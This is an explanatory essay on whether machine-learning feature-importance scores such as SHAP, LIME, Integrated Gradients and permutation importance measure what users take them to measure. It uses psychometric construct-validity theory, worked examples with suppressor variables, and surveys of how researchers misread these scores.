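# Do feature-importance scores measure what they claim? The construct validity of machine learning explanations

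## What feature-importance scores are, and what construct validity asks of them

A feature-importance score, or attribution score, is a number that expresses how much one input matters to a machine learning model, either across all of the model's predictions or in a single one. The inputs, called features, might be a patient's heart rate, a pixel of a photograph, or a word in a sentence. Engineers use the scores to look for faults in a model, companies use them to give reasons for a decision, and scientists use them to learn about the data used to build the model. Psychologists ask whether their tests have construct validity, that is, whether a score measures the property its users take it to measure, which they call the construct. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe a construct directly. A psychologist cannot check an anxiety test, for example, by observing how anxious a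 person is and comparing that with her score.

Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, imagines a patient, Jack, whom a highly accurate model diagnoses with a rare disease. Jack has no symptoms, the treatment is dangerous, and the software company will tell his doctor only that the model is very accurate. In a version of this case with invented numbers, the model gives Jack a 62% probability of disease, compared with 20% for an average patient. An explanation tool returns four scores in percentage points: +30 for heart rate, +12 for hour of admission, 0 for age, and 0 for the level of a certain blood protein. The scores add up to the 42-point difference between Jack and the average patient.

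It is unclear whether the doctor may conclude from the +30 that the output would fall if Jack's heart beat more slowly, that heart rate accounts for 30 of the 42 points, or that people with fast hearts tend to have this disease. The zeros are also unclear. A zero for the protein could mean that the model gives it no weight or that the protein has nothing to do with the disease.

### The arithmetic behind the scores

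Real models are usually far too complicated to write down. Jack's is short:

$$f = 20 + 1\cdot(\text{heart rate}-70) + 1.5\cdot(\text{hour}-12) + 2\cdot(\text{age}-50) + 0\cdot\text{protein}$$

On average, patients have a heart rate of 70 beats a minute, arrive at noon and are 50 years old. Jack has a heart rate of 100 beats a minute, arrived at eight in the evening and is 50 years old.

The simplest score is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. For Jack it is 1 point per beat, 1.5 per hour, 2 per year of age and 0 for the protein. With images, researchers compute a gradient for every pixel and draw the results as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map. The term now also covers heatmaps of other scores. A gradient measures the slope at a single point, so it can miss how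 a feature affects the output at other values. If a model's output rose steeply with heart rate up to 90 and then stayed flat, the gradient at Jack's heart rate of 100 would be zero.

Most other scores for single predictions need a comparison case, the baseline, written $x'$. They divide up the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the common choices: a row of zeros, the population mean, random draws from the training data, or something suited to the material, such as a blurred copy of an image. Integrated Gradients takes the straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradient along it:

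$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

With the average patient as baseline, this yields exactly the list that Jack's doctor received.

The scores in that list add up to the 42-point gap because Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, which requires that $\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$, where $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$. It also satisfies linearity, which means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs, or $\phi_i(af+bg) = a\,\phi_i(f) + b\,\phi_i(g)$. A hospital that averages two models can therefore average their scores too. The plain gradient satisfies linearity but not completeness.

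SHAP values, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, come from a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members (he proved it to be the only rule that meets a short list of fairness conditions). Reveal the features to the model one at a time, in some order, and note how far the output moves when each feature's turn comes. Then average over all possible orders. For $d$ features that make up the set $N$, the result is

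$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Everything here is fixed except the value function $v$, which stands for the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. A model that takes four numbers can't produce an output from two, so someone has to decide how to handle the missing values. The interventional choice fills them in from the baseline, regardless of the known features' values. The conditional choice averages the model's output over cases that share the known values. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only when the features are independent.

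Suppose, in Jack's case, that the protein level rises and falls in exact step with heart rate, which is why the model can do without it, and that the other features are independent. The interventional SHAP values are still +30 for heart rate and 0 for the protein. Under the conditional choice, learning either the protein level or the heart rate raises the expected output by 30 points, and learning the other afterwards adds nothing. Averaging over all orders gives each of the two +15. Both sets of scores are SHAP values for the same prediction by the same model, and both satisfy completeness.

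Different methods can also give different scores for independent features if the features interact, even when every score is computed correctly. For example, $f = x_1 x_2^2$ rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$. The gradients at the input are 1 and 2. Integrated Gradients assigns $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$, because the squared feature has twice the slope at every point on the line from baseline to input. The Shapley rule assigns $\tfrac12$ to each, because neither feature changes the output without the other. Whichever feature is added second gets all the credit, and each is second in half of the orderings.

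LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the model $f$ near one input $x$ with a simpler model. It generates many altered copies $z$ of $x$, runs $f$ on each, and gives more weight $\pi_x(z)$ to copies closer to $x$. It then fits a linear function $g$ that keeps $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z))^2$ small, and uses the coefficients of $g$ as scores. The user decides what counts as close. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which applies to neural networks, starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below according to how much each contributed to the result. It repeats this layer by layer until the whole score has been divided among the input features. The rule for dividing varies between versions of the method.

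Permutation importance is a score for a whole model. Leo Breiman proposed it in 2001 for random forests, which are collections of decision trees. The analyst measures the model's error on a set of cases, shuffles one feature's column so that each case receives somebody else's value, and measures the error again:

$$\text{PI}_j = \text{error with column } j \text{ shuffled} - \text{error on the intact data}$$

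Shuffling a feature's values breaks its tie to the outcome, but also its ties to the other features. Watson gives an example from the statisticians Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch, in which a model includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces records of pregnant men. The training data contained no such records, so the model may predict poorly for them, and pregnancy would then get a high score even if it were unrelated to the outcome.

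### Three properties under one name

Jack's +30 can be read as a measure of any of three constructs. Model dependence is how the model's output changes when the feature changes. Contribution is the feature's share of the gap between the output and a reference output. Target association is the statistical relation between the feature and the real outcome, here the disease. In Jack's case, suppose that age, heart rate and the protein are associated with the disease, while the hour of admission is not and got its weight from a quirk of the training sample.

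| Feature | Model dependence | Contribution for Jack | Target association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 1 point per beat | +30 | yes |
| Hour of admission | 1.5 points per hour | +12 | none |
| Age | 2 points per year | 0 | yes |
| Blood protein | none | 0 | yes |

Age and the protein have the same score for opposite reasons. The model depends on age, but Jack is of average age. If the tool had used a 45-year-old as its baseline, age would have scored +10 and the gap would have been 52 points. The hour of admission has a sizeable score but is unrelated to the disease. Its permutation importance on new patients would be zero, because shuffling a column that is unrelated to the outcome and the other features leaves the data statistically unchanged. So a feature can change every prediction and still have no permutation importance. For the score to be nonzero, the feature must affect the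 output, and that effect must help or harm accuracy.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines several ways in which a feature can be irrelevant. Functional irrelevance depends only on the prediction function. It can mean that the function does not vary with the feature anywhere, that it does not vary with the feature in a neighbourhood of the input, or that its gradient with respect to the feature is zero at the input. Each condition implies the next, but not the reverse. Statistical irrelevance means that the feature carries no information about the outcome, either by itself or beyond what the other features supply. A feature is irrelevant to risk if the best achievable model does no worse without it. Causal irrelevance means that intervening to change the feature would not change the outcome's distribution.

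These questions have different answers for Jack's heart rate. The model's function varies with heart rate, which by itself carries information about the disease. But because the protein moves in step with it, heart rate adds no information beyond the other features, and a hospital that stopped recording it could retrain the model on the protein without losing accuracy. None of the scores shows whether slowing Jack's heart would improve his health. Watson recounts a real case in which theLOW risk a model predicted would have been a poor guide to treatment. Researchers trained a neural network to triage pneumonia patients and found that it assigned a low risk of death to those with asthma. Doctors had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. A negative score for asthma would have accurately described both the model and the association in the records,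 but using it to decide who could wait for care would have been disastrous.

Watson objects that the field demands fidelity without specifying what an explanation should be faithful to. It could be the model or the system being modeled, in this case Jack's body. He traces the long dispute over value functions to this ambiguity. Advocates of marginal measures, which treat the features as independent, argue that only their measures recover what drives the model, while advocates of conditional measures argue that only theirs recover what drives the data. Watson sees no conflict to settle because the two camps are answering different questions. If Jack suspects that the model has discriminated against him by race, he needs a marginal measure. If his doctor trusts the model and hopes to learn about the biology, she needs a conditional measure and a causal model of the disease.

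The diagnosis is persuasive, but it needs more than two targets. Model dependence and contribution both fall on the model side of Watson's distinction, yet they can differ. The model depends heavily on age, but Jack's age contributes nothing to his prediction. The word "conditional" also has two meanings here. Conditional SHAP values credit the protein with 15 points, whereas a test of whether the protein adds information beyond the other features would find that it adds none.

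*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) concludes that even when a model predicts the data perfectly, scores that are true of the model are not guaranteed to be true of the world. We can see why in Jack's hospital. If we replace heart rate in the formula with the protein, suitably rescaled, the new model gives each patient the same output as the old one, but the two features swap interventional scores.

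### What psychologists require of a score

The term "construct validity" dates from the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association was working out what researchers should investigate before a test is published. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, developed the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Some tests can be checked against an obvious criterion. For example, an employer who wants to predict job performance can compare test scores with performance. Construct validation becomes necessary when no such criterion is fully adequate. Feature-importance scores usually need it because, for most models in use, nobody has a list of true importances to compare them with.

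Cronbach and Meehl's main example is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to judge how well the test predicts sweating. But if somebody interprets the test as a measure of anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition, and more evidence is needed. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but negligibly with social class and vocational aim. The negligible correlations count against ambition, which should correlate with both class and vocational aim. These findings support the anxiety interpretation because a theory of anxiety predicted which correlations would appear and which would not. Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network, a set of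 laws that relate constructs to each other and, at some points, to things that people can observe.

If an attribution score means what its users take it to mean, certain observable results should follow. For example, if scores measure how much a model depends on each feature, altering a high-scoring feature should change the output more than altering a low-scoring one. Two networks that compute the same function should also have the same scores, even if they are built differently, and randomizing a network's learned weights should change its scores.

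Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine two psychologists, one who takes aggressiveness to mean overt assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not, and there can be no public validation until they agree on the network. Watson describes the same disagreement about "importance". Cronbach and Meehl also accept mathematics as evidence, so a proof about a formula can count against a feature-importance score before anyone runs an experiment. In their example, researchers had measured empathy by how well a judge predicted another person's answers to a questionnaire, until an analysis of the scoring formula showed that the result depended on how the judge saw people in general.

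Cronbach and Meehl reserve construct validation for qualities that lack an operational definition. The SHAP value has an exact definition, so by that standard it needs no construct validation when people read it only as the quantity its formula defines. Hardly anyone reads it that way. The doctor who sees +30 wants to know about the model or about Jack, so she is interpreting the score as a measure of something beyond its definition, and that interpretation needs validation.

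Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed testing validity by measuring several traits, each by several methods, and tabulating all the correlations. Different measures of one trait should agree, which is convergent validity. A measure should also not respond to things other than its construct, which is discriminant validity, and some tests have failed this requirement because they correlated too highly with tests of something else. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske cite, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings evidently reflected the method, or a general liking for the child, much more than courtesy.

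Agreement between two nearly identical methods shows only reliability, the consistency of a measure across repetitions, items or raters. Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as regions of one scale, on which agreement is stronger evidence of validity the more the methods differ. Two heatmaps derived from the same gradients may match only because they share those gradients. For attribution scores, it therefore matters whether methods with little in common agree, and whether a score stays the same when only something irrelevant changes. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz and Loercher, 2024) borrows a scheme from psychometric testing to check the reliability of the metrics researchers use to grade saliency maps, though a reliable metric can still be consistently wrong.

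By 1995 the emphasis had moved from tests to what people conclude from them. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick insists that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. On that view, we can ask whether a particular SHAP value is valid as a statement about the disease, but not whether SHAP is valid in general. Messick names two ways an interpretation can fail. First, a test may leave out part of the construct, which he calls construct underrepresentation. A gradient has this fault when it is read as the model's overall dependence on a feature, as the flat stretch above 90 beats a minute showed. Second, the scores may respond to something other than the construct, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. His example is a test of subject knowledge that is hard to read, so that poor readers score too low. The pregnant men in permutation importance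 are a source of such variance, as are the random draws in LIME.

Whether an influence on a score is irrelevant depends on how the score is interpreted. Messick notes that hard prose in a test does no harm to predictions of job performance if the job requires reading as well as knowledge. Similarly, a feature-importance score should shift with the baseline if the user wants to know why Jack's output differs from the average patient's, but the shift adds irrelevant variation if the user wants to know whether the model relies on age.

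Criterion validity is a narrower test of whether a measure predicts an outcome that the construct should predict. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025), which applies these distinctions to the evaluation of AI systems, adds that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. A user who claims only that the model's output will drop if Jack's heart rate drops can test this by running the model again with a lower heart rate.

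Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, do not accept that webs of correlation can establish validity. They propose that a test is valid if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On their account, researchers should focus more on how the attribute produces the score and less on how it relates to other attributes. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account to this one for tests of large language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for reasoning or morality to exist inside such a model. He finds Messick's approach too broad and of little help in defining the construct.

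The doubt about whether the measured attribute exists is much weaker for attribution scores, at least when the attribute is model dependence. How a function's output changes with its inputs is a fact about the function. Researchers can vary this dependence at will, which psychologists can seldom do with anxiety. Researchers can build one model that depends on a feature and another that does not, then check whether the scores distinguish them. Contribution fits Borsboom's conditions less easily, because it is defined only relative to a baseline, which the user chooses.

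### How often anyone asks

In *Position*, a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues tried to measure how much of this checking takes place. They collected 617 papers on explaining models from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each. Of these papers, 77% introduced new methods and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve. Many researchers seem to test whether their explanations are accurate without formally defining what the explanations are for.

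These percentages are rough. Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 of the questions by hand and agreed with the language model on 22 of them (88%). With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. If perhaps one answer in eight is wrong, a figure of 11% could be off by a good deal in either direction. The survey also covers every kind of explanation, and only 18% of the papers dealt with feature attribution or saliency maps. For feature-based explanations, Moshkovitz and colleagues report that the field has no agreed formal definition and that tests of faithfulness capture different things, so one method can pass some and fail others.

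They also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Feature attribution was the most popular approach, used by 70.6% of them across 16 techniques. Their goals included understanding patterns in data (58.8%) and debugging a model (52.9%). Understanding data calls for target association and debugging calls for model dependence, yet people use the same family of tools for both. More of them chose their method for ease of use (52.9%) than for the rigorous research behind it (29.4%).

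Of the respondents, 23.5%, or eight people, either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. Another 44.1% compared the explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility, or how well an explanation fits what people expect. A plausible explanation may still be unfaithful. For example, a doctor would accept a high score for heart rate whether or not the model gave heart rate any weight.

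Even so, 44.1% of respondents said the explanations had helped significantly, and another 32.4% said they had helped moderately, though Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to take part. They also consider the objection that theory can wait, since deep learning methods worked long before anyone understood them. They answer that rising accuracy gave deep learning a clear signal of progress, and that research on explanations has nothing comparable. Psychology has not met its own standard either. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack observes that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

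## A linear model that gives weight to a feature unrelated to the outcome

More data would have removed the weight that Jack's model gave to the hour of admission, which is unrelated to the disease. But some features that have no association with the outcome keep their weight however much data there is, because even the best possible model would predict less well without them. These features, which statisticians call suppressor variables, improve predictions by cancelling noise in another feature.

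*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a case from brain recording. One sensor picks up the signal that researchers want, mixed with a stronger signal from the patient's heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the wanted signal, so the best linear classifier gives the sensors weights of 1 and −1. Neuroscientists commonly read such weights as a map of where the signal occurs, which here would wrongly place it at both sensors. In the extreme case, a surgeon who relied on the map to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

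### Two models small enough to solve by hand

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, build their case on two examples with two features each. In the first, the outcome $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

$$X_1 = Y + \eta_1, \qquad X_2 = \eta_2,$$

where $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are normal noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The outcome does not enter $X_2$ at all, so the two are independent. Yet the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

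$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and equal variances, the weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.8.

The model gives weight to $X_2$ because $X_2$ is correlated with $\eta_1$, the noise in $X_1$. The best estimate of $\eta_1$ from $X_2$ is $0.8X_2$, and subtracting it from $X_1$ leaves noise with 36% of the original variance. If $\eta_1$ has unit variance, the sign of $X_1$ alone gives the right class 84% of the time, and the sign of $X_1 - 0.8X_2$ gives it 95% of the time, even though the sign of $X_2$ alone does no better than chance.

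A suppressor can have the larger weight. In a similar example from the neuroimaging paper, the first channel correlates 0.83 with the class and the second 0.04, but the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first and reaches a correlation of 0.92. The second channel's weight is partly a matter of units, since that channel varies much less than the first. If we rescale both to the same variance, its weight is a little under half of the first's, which is still large for a channel with no signal in it.

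The second example has no leftover noise. Here $X_2$ and $Y$ are independent, and

$$X_1 = Y - X_2.$$

The best model is $f = X_1 + X_2$, which equals $Y$ exactly.

Haufe and colleagues think suppressors are widespread in real data. For instance, a disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model would use age to correct the blood pressure reading, so age would get a weight. Lighting or weather could have the same role in photographs.

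### The scores a suppressor receives

Suppose that $Y$ and $X_2$ in the second example have mean zero and unit variance. The intact model makes no errors. Shuffling $X_2$ changes the prediction to $Y - X_2 + \tilde X_2$, where $\tilde X_2$ is the shuffled value. The error is the difference between two independent draws of $X_2$, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to 2. Shuffling $X_1$ makes the error the difference between two independent draws of $X_1$. Each draw has a variance of 2 (1 from $Y$ and 1 from $X_2$), so the mean squared error rises to 4. Permutation importance therefore gives $X_2$ half the importance of $X_1$, even though $X_2$ has zero correlation with the outcome and $X_1$ has a correlation of 0.71.

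If the variables are normal, unrealistic combinations of values, like the pregnant men of the last section, produce only half of the score. We can check this by redrawing $X_2$ only from values that go with the case's $X_1$. Knowing $X_1$ removes half of the variance of $X_2$, so the mean squared difference between the original and redrawn values is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$. The score therefore falls from 2 to 1.

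Scores for single predictions have the same problem. Suppose $Y=1$ and $X_2=2$, so that $X_1=-1$, and the baseline is the average case, $(0,0)$. The gradient is 1 for both features. Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP values both assign −1 to $X_1$, which correlates with the outcome, and +2, twice the prediction, to $X_2$, which does not.

If the variables are normal, the conditional SHAP values are 0.25 for $X_1$ and 0.75 for $X_2$. Learning $X_2$ first does not change the expected output, but learning it after $X_1$ raises the expected output from −0.5 to 1, and averaging the two orders gives 0.75. So even the conditional measure that Watson recommends for learning about the biology would attribute most of the credit to a feature that is unrelated to the outcome on its own.

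Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the general formulas for the first example in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. Whenever the two noise terms correlate, $X_2$ gets a non-zero score from the gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients, both kinds of SHAP value and permutation importance. Layer-wise relevance propagation also gives it a non-zero score, because its scores reduce to the weights when the model is linear. $X_2$ also affects partial dependence plots, which show the average output at each value of a feature. Counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision, always alter $X_2$.

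A score computed only from the model and the input cannot show whether $X_2$ carries information about the outcome or only cancels noise. Suppose that in a second case $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and $Y = X_1 + X_2$. Both features now correlate with the outcome, but the best model is still $f = X_1 + X_2$. Its gradient is therefore unchanged, and so are its Integrated Gradients from a fixed baseline. The simplicity of the model does not help, since a person reading the two weights would see the same values in both cases.

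Some methods do give the suppressor a score of exactly zero. The neuroimaging paper proposes replacing a linear model's weights with its activation pattern, the covariance of each feature with the model's output. In the second example, this covariance is 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$. The feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) takes the average output at each value of a feature and measures how much that average varies. Since the output equals $Y$, its average is zero at every value of $X_2$, so the FIRM score of $X_2$ is also zero. Wilming and colleagues say such methods succeed because they use the correlations in the data. That cannot be the full explanation, because conditional SHAP values also use those correlations and still give the suppressor a nonzero score. The methods that succeed here relate the output to one feature at a time.

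### Should importance require association?

Haufe and colleagues (2026) propose a condition that they call the statistical association property. A method has it if an important score for a feature always indicates a statistical association between that feature and the outcome:

$$X_j \text{ scored as important} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y,$$

where $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". They present it as necessary for the usual purposes of an explanation, though not sufficient. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier test of the same idea on simulated data, it appears as the minimum that people assume when somebody tells them a feature is important.

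The argument for the condition is that explanations can mislead people without it. A doctor who sees a high score for age, and knows that age has nothing to do with the disease, may reject a model that is correctly adjusting blood pressure for age. A biologist may spend a year studying a gene that only cancels noise in the measurement of another. An auditor who finds that a hiring model gives weight to sex may conclude that it favours men, when the weight might instead remove the influence of sex from another feature. Following an explanation's recommendation to change a suppressor may change the model's output without affecting the real outcome.

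But the model does depend on $X_2$. Raising $X_2$ by one unit while holding $X_1$ fixed raises the output of $X_1 + X_2$ by one. If the instrument that measures $X_2$ broke and always returned the average value of $X_2$, the model's mean squared error would rise from 0 to 1, and retraining without $X_2$ would only reduce it to 0.5. An engineer who dropped $X_2$ because the activation pattern gives it a zero would make a perfect model inaccurate. A score meant to measure the model's dependence on $X_2$ should therefore be non-zero.

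"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks," which introduced Integrated Gradients, requires a condition called sensitivity, under which a feature must get a non-zero score if an input and its baseline differ only in that feature and have different outputs. In the second example, the inputs $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ differ only in $X_2$ and have outputs of 0 and 1, so $X_2$ must get a non-zero score to satisfy sensitivity. But under the association condition, $X_2$ cannot count as important. No method can satisfy both conditions, and no experiment can decide between them, because they belong to different constructs.

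Haufe and colleagues question whether a model "uses" a feature at all when its output is independent of that feature. In the second example, if something in the world raised $X_2$ by one unit, $X_1$ would fall by one unit and the output would not change. The engineer's observation is also correct, because he changes one input while holding the other fixed. Model dependence concerns this kind of change. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to prune unused features needs to know which ones the model uses, but they object that a regulator or a physician cannot learn from the same list why the model uses them.

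The condition itself also has a problem, as an example in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) shows. Two fair coins are tossed, and the outcome is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Each coin by itself is independent of the outcome, but together they determine it. Applied strictly, the condition would rule out calling either coin important, although there is no noise to cancel and nothing else to predict from. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that they define importance one feature at a time in a linear setting, and they leave interactions to later work. The condition is therefore sound for claims that a feature is related to the outcome by itself, but too strict for claims that it carries information about the outcome in combination with others. Even $X_2$ in the second example carries such information, since anyone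 who knows $X_1$ can use $X_2$ to work out $Y$.

### Which association each measure detects

The coins and the suppressor show that a feature can be associated with the target in more than one sense. Ewald and colleagues distinguish three, using the example of a doctor with several biomarkers. She may want to know whether a biomarker is associated with the disease by itself, whether it adds anything once she has all the others, or whether it adds anything to a particular set she might measure instead. The first is marginal importance, and the other two are conditional importance. ("Marginal" means something different in the dispute over SHAP values.) Neither kind implies the other, since a suppressor has only conditional importance and a noisy copy of a perfect predictor has only marginal importance. Ewald and colleagues conclude that no single score can reveal more than one of these associations.

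They then prove what a non-zero value implies when a measure scores a whole model by its errors. The table lists their results alongside the values for the second example, with normal variables and squared error. Conditional feature importance is the redrawing test described above. Leave-one-covariate-out retrains the model without the feature and measures how much the error rises. Leave-one-covariate-in trains a model on that feature alone and measures how much it improves on a constant guess. SAGE applies the Shapley rule to the model's accuracy instead of its output, and here it handles missing features the conditional way.

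| Measure | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | What a non-zero value implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 | Association by itself, but only if the feature is independent of the others given the outcome |
| Conditional feature importance | 2 | 1 | Association given all other features |
| Leave-one-covariate-out | 1 | 0.5 | Association given all other features, if both models are the best possible |
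| Conditional SAGE value | 0.75 | 0.25 | Association given some set of other features (possibly none), if the model is the best possible |
| Leave-one-covariate-in | 0.5 | 0 | Association by itself, if the model is the best possible |

Only leave-one-covariate-in gives the suppressor a score of zero, and it is the only measure in the table that detects marginal association without restrictions on how the features relate to each other. As Ewald and colleagues note, an ordinary test of independence between the feature and the outcome would detect that association equally well, and it needs no machine learning model.

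Permutation importance does worst, because its condition fails whenever features are dependent on each other. Ewald and colleagues give a counterexample with two identical features, $X_2 = X_1$, an outcome unrelated to both, and the model $f = X_1 - X_2$. The model always predicts zero, which is the best possible prediction, and its squared error is 1. Shuffling $X_1$ raises the error to 3, so $X_1$ has an importance of 2. The suppressor $X_2$ in the second example had the same importance, but it was necessary for perfect prediction, whereas here neither feature helps predict the outcome, alone or together. The score correctly reflects that both models depend on the shuffled feature, but it doesn't show whether that feature helps predict the outcome.

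This can happen in trained models too. In a simulation, Ewald and colleagues generated 10,000 cases with five features. The outcome depended on $X_4$ and $X_5$. $X_3$ was closely tied to $X_4$, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ were near copies of each other with no connection to the outcome. A linear model with interaction terms explained 99.7% of the variance in test data, but it included the term $0.36X_1 - 0.36X_2$, which cancels almost perfectly unless one feature is shuffled without the other. Permutation importance does exactly that, so it marked both $X_1$ and $X_2$ as relevant. It also missed $X_3$, which is associated with the outcome, presumably because the model relied on $X_4$ instead. Leave-one-covariate-in correctly identified $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$. The conditional measures identified $X_5$ but missed $X_4$, even though the outcome depends on it directly, because $X_3$ is such a good substitute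 that removing $X_4$ barely worsens predictions.

Zeros are harder to interpret than non-zero values. If a feature affects only the spread of the outcome and not its average, the model with the lowest squared error does not use it, so its importance is zero even though it is associated with the outcome. For most of these measures, a zero implies independence only if the model predicts the full probability distribution of the outcome as well as possible. Nobody can be certain that a model meets this condition or the "best possible" conditions in the table.

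### Conclusions about data in business research

Researchers use attribution scores as evidence about the world. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, collected 150 papers from the business literature since 2018 that applied SHAP or LIME to a model. Of these, 42% clearly drew conclusions about the data, and another 15% used wording that readers could take that way. About three quarters of the clear cases appeared in leading journals. Typical claims were that a positive SHAP value means a feature raises the outcome, or that the features with the largest values matter most to it. One study that Ragodos and colleagues cite treated SHAP values as evidence of what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and advised managers to plan accordingly.

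To test such inferences, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applications with ten features and a linear approval rule that they chose. Credit score had the largest coefficient, at 5, while delinquent payments had −0.75 and being married had 0.1. A neural network trained on these data classified 86% of new applicants correctly. The researchers then checked whether the SHAP and LIME scores for 100 applicants matched the true effects in sign, in the order of the features, and in which features ranked highest. Neither method did well on any of the three measures. SHAP did worse than LIME on all of them, although 91% of the surveyed papers used SHAP and only 14% used LIME.

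For example, John, a simulated applicant, has no delinquent payments, and delinquency receives his largest positive SHAP value. Ragodos and colleagues count this as a mistake because delinquency lowers the chance of approval. But the sign is right as a measure of contribution, because the average applicant has about twelve delinquent payments and John's clean record helped him. In a linear model with independent features, an interventional SHAP value is the coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean, so its sign is the opposite of the coefficient's for everyone below the mean. When a feature is spread evenly around its mean, even perfect SHAP values for a perfect model would match the coefficient's sign for only about half of the applicants. LIME's scores, at least with the settings used here, are slopes, which is what the test required.

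Marriage slightly favours approval under the true rule and John is married, so his score for being married should be positive, whether it measures contribution or effect. It is negative, perhaps because the network learned the wrong sign for a feature that matters so little. The experiment therefore mixes errors in the model with a mismatch between constructs, and the mismatch would remain even if the model were flawless.

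Ragodos and colleagues recognise the mismatch. Their first remedy for SHAP is to divide each value by the feature's distance from its mean, which turns a contribution back into a slope. Averaging the scores from several accurate models also looked promising, but combining SHAP with LIME did not help. None of the remedies removed the problem. Ragodos and colleagues recommend that researchers use the scores to suggest hypotheses about data and test those hypotheses by other means. Their rule contained no pure suppressor, so the failures they found are in addition to those that Haufe and colleagues describe.

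### The defence of imperfect methods

Christoph Molnar, a statistician who has written a book on SHAP, thinks practitioners can take such criticism too far. In Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, he accepts most of the objections as guidance for research but calls abandoning the methods because of them "explainability perfectionism". He compares the methods to toasters, which he thinks do more good than harm even though he once got an electric shock from misusing one. A scenario in which a method misleads people does not show that the method is harmful on balance. Showing that would require sampling its actual uses and measuring their success, which Molnar considers practically infeasible.

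He also argues from experience. When he has used permutation importance, partial dependence plots and SHAP on the same model, they have usually given a coherent picture of how it works. Even with correlated features, partial dependence plots mostly looked similar to plots designed to handle correlation. SHAP values are also easy to interpret in simple cases. If we plot a linear model's SHAP values for a feature against the feature's values, the points fall on a line whose slope is the feature's coefficient.

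This is a good defence of the scores as measures of the model, which is how Molnar presents it, but it does not show that they describe the data. In the second example, the same plot for $X_2$ would be a perfectly straight line with a slope of 1, even though $X_2$ has zero correlation with the outcome. The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. Permutation importance, partial dependence plots and interventional SHAP values all vary a feature without regard to the others, so they can agree with each other and all give a wrong picture of how the feature relates to the outcome.

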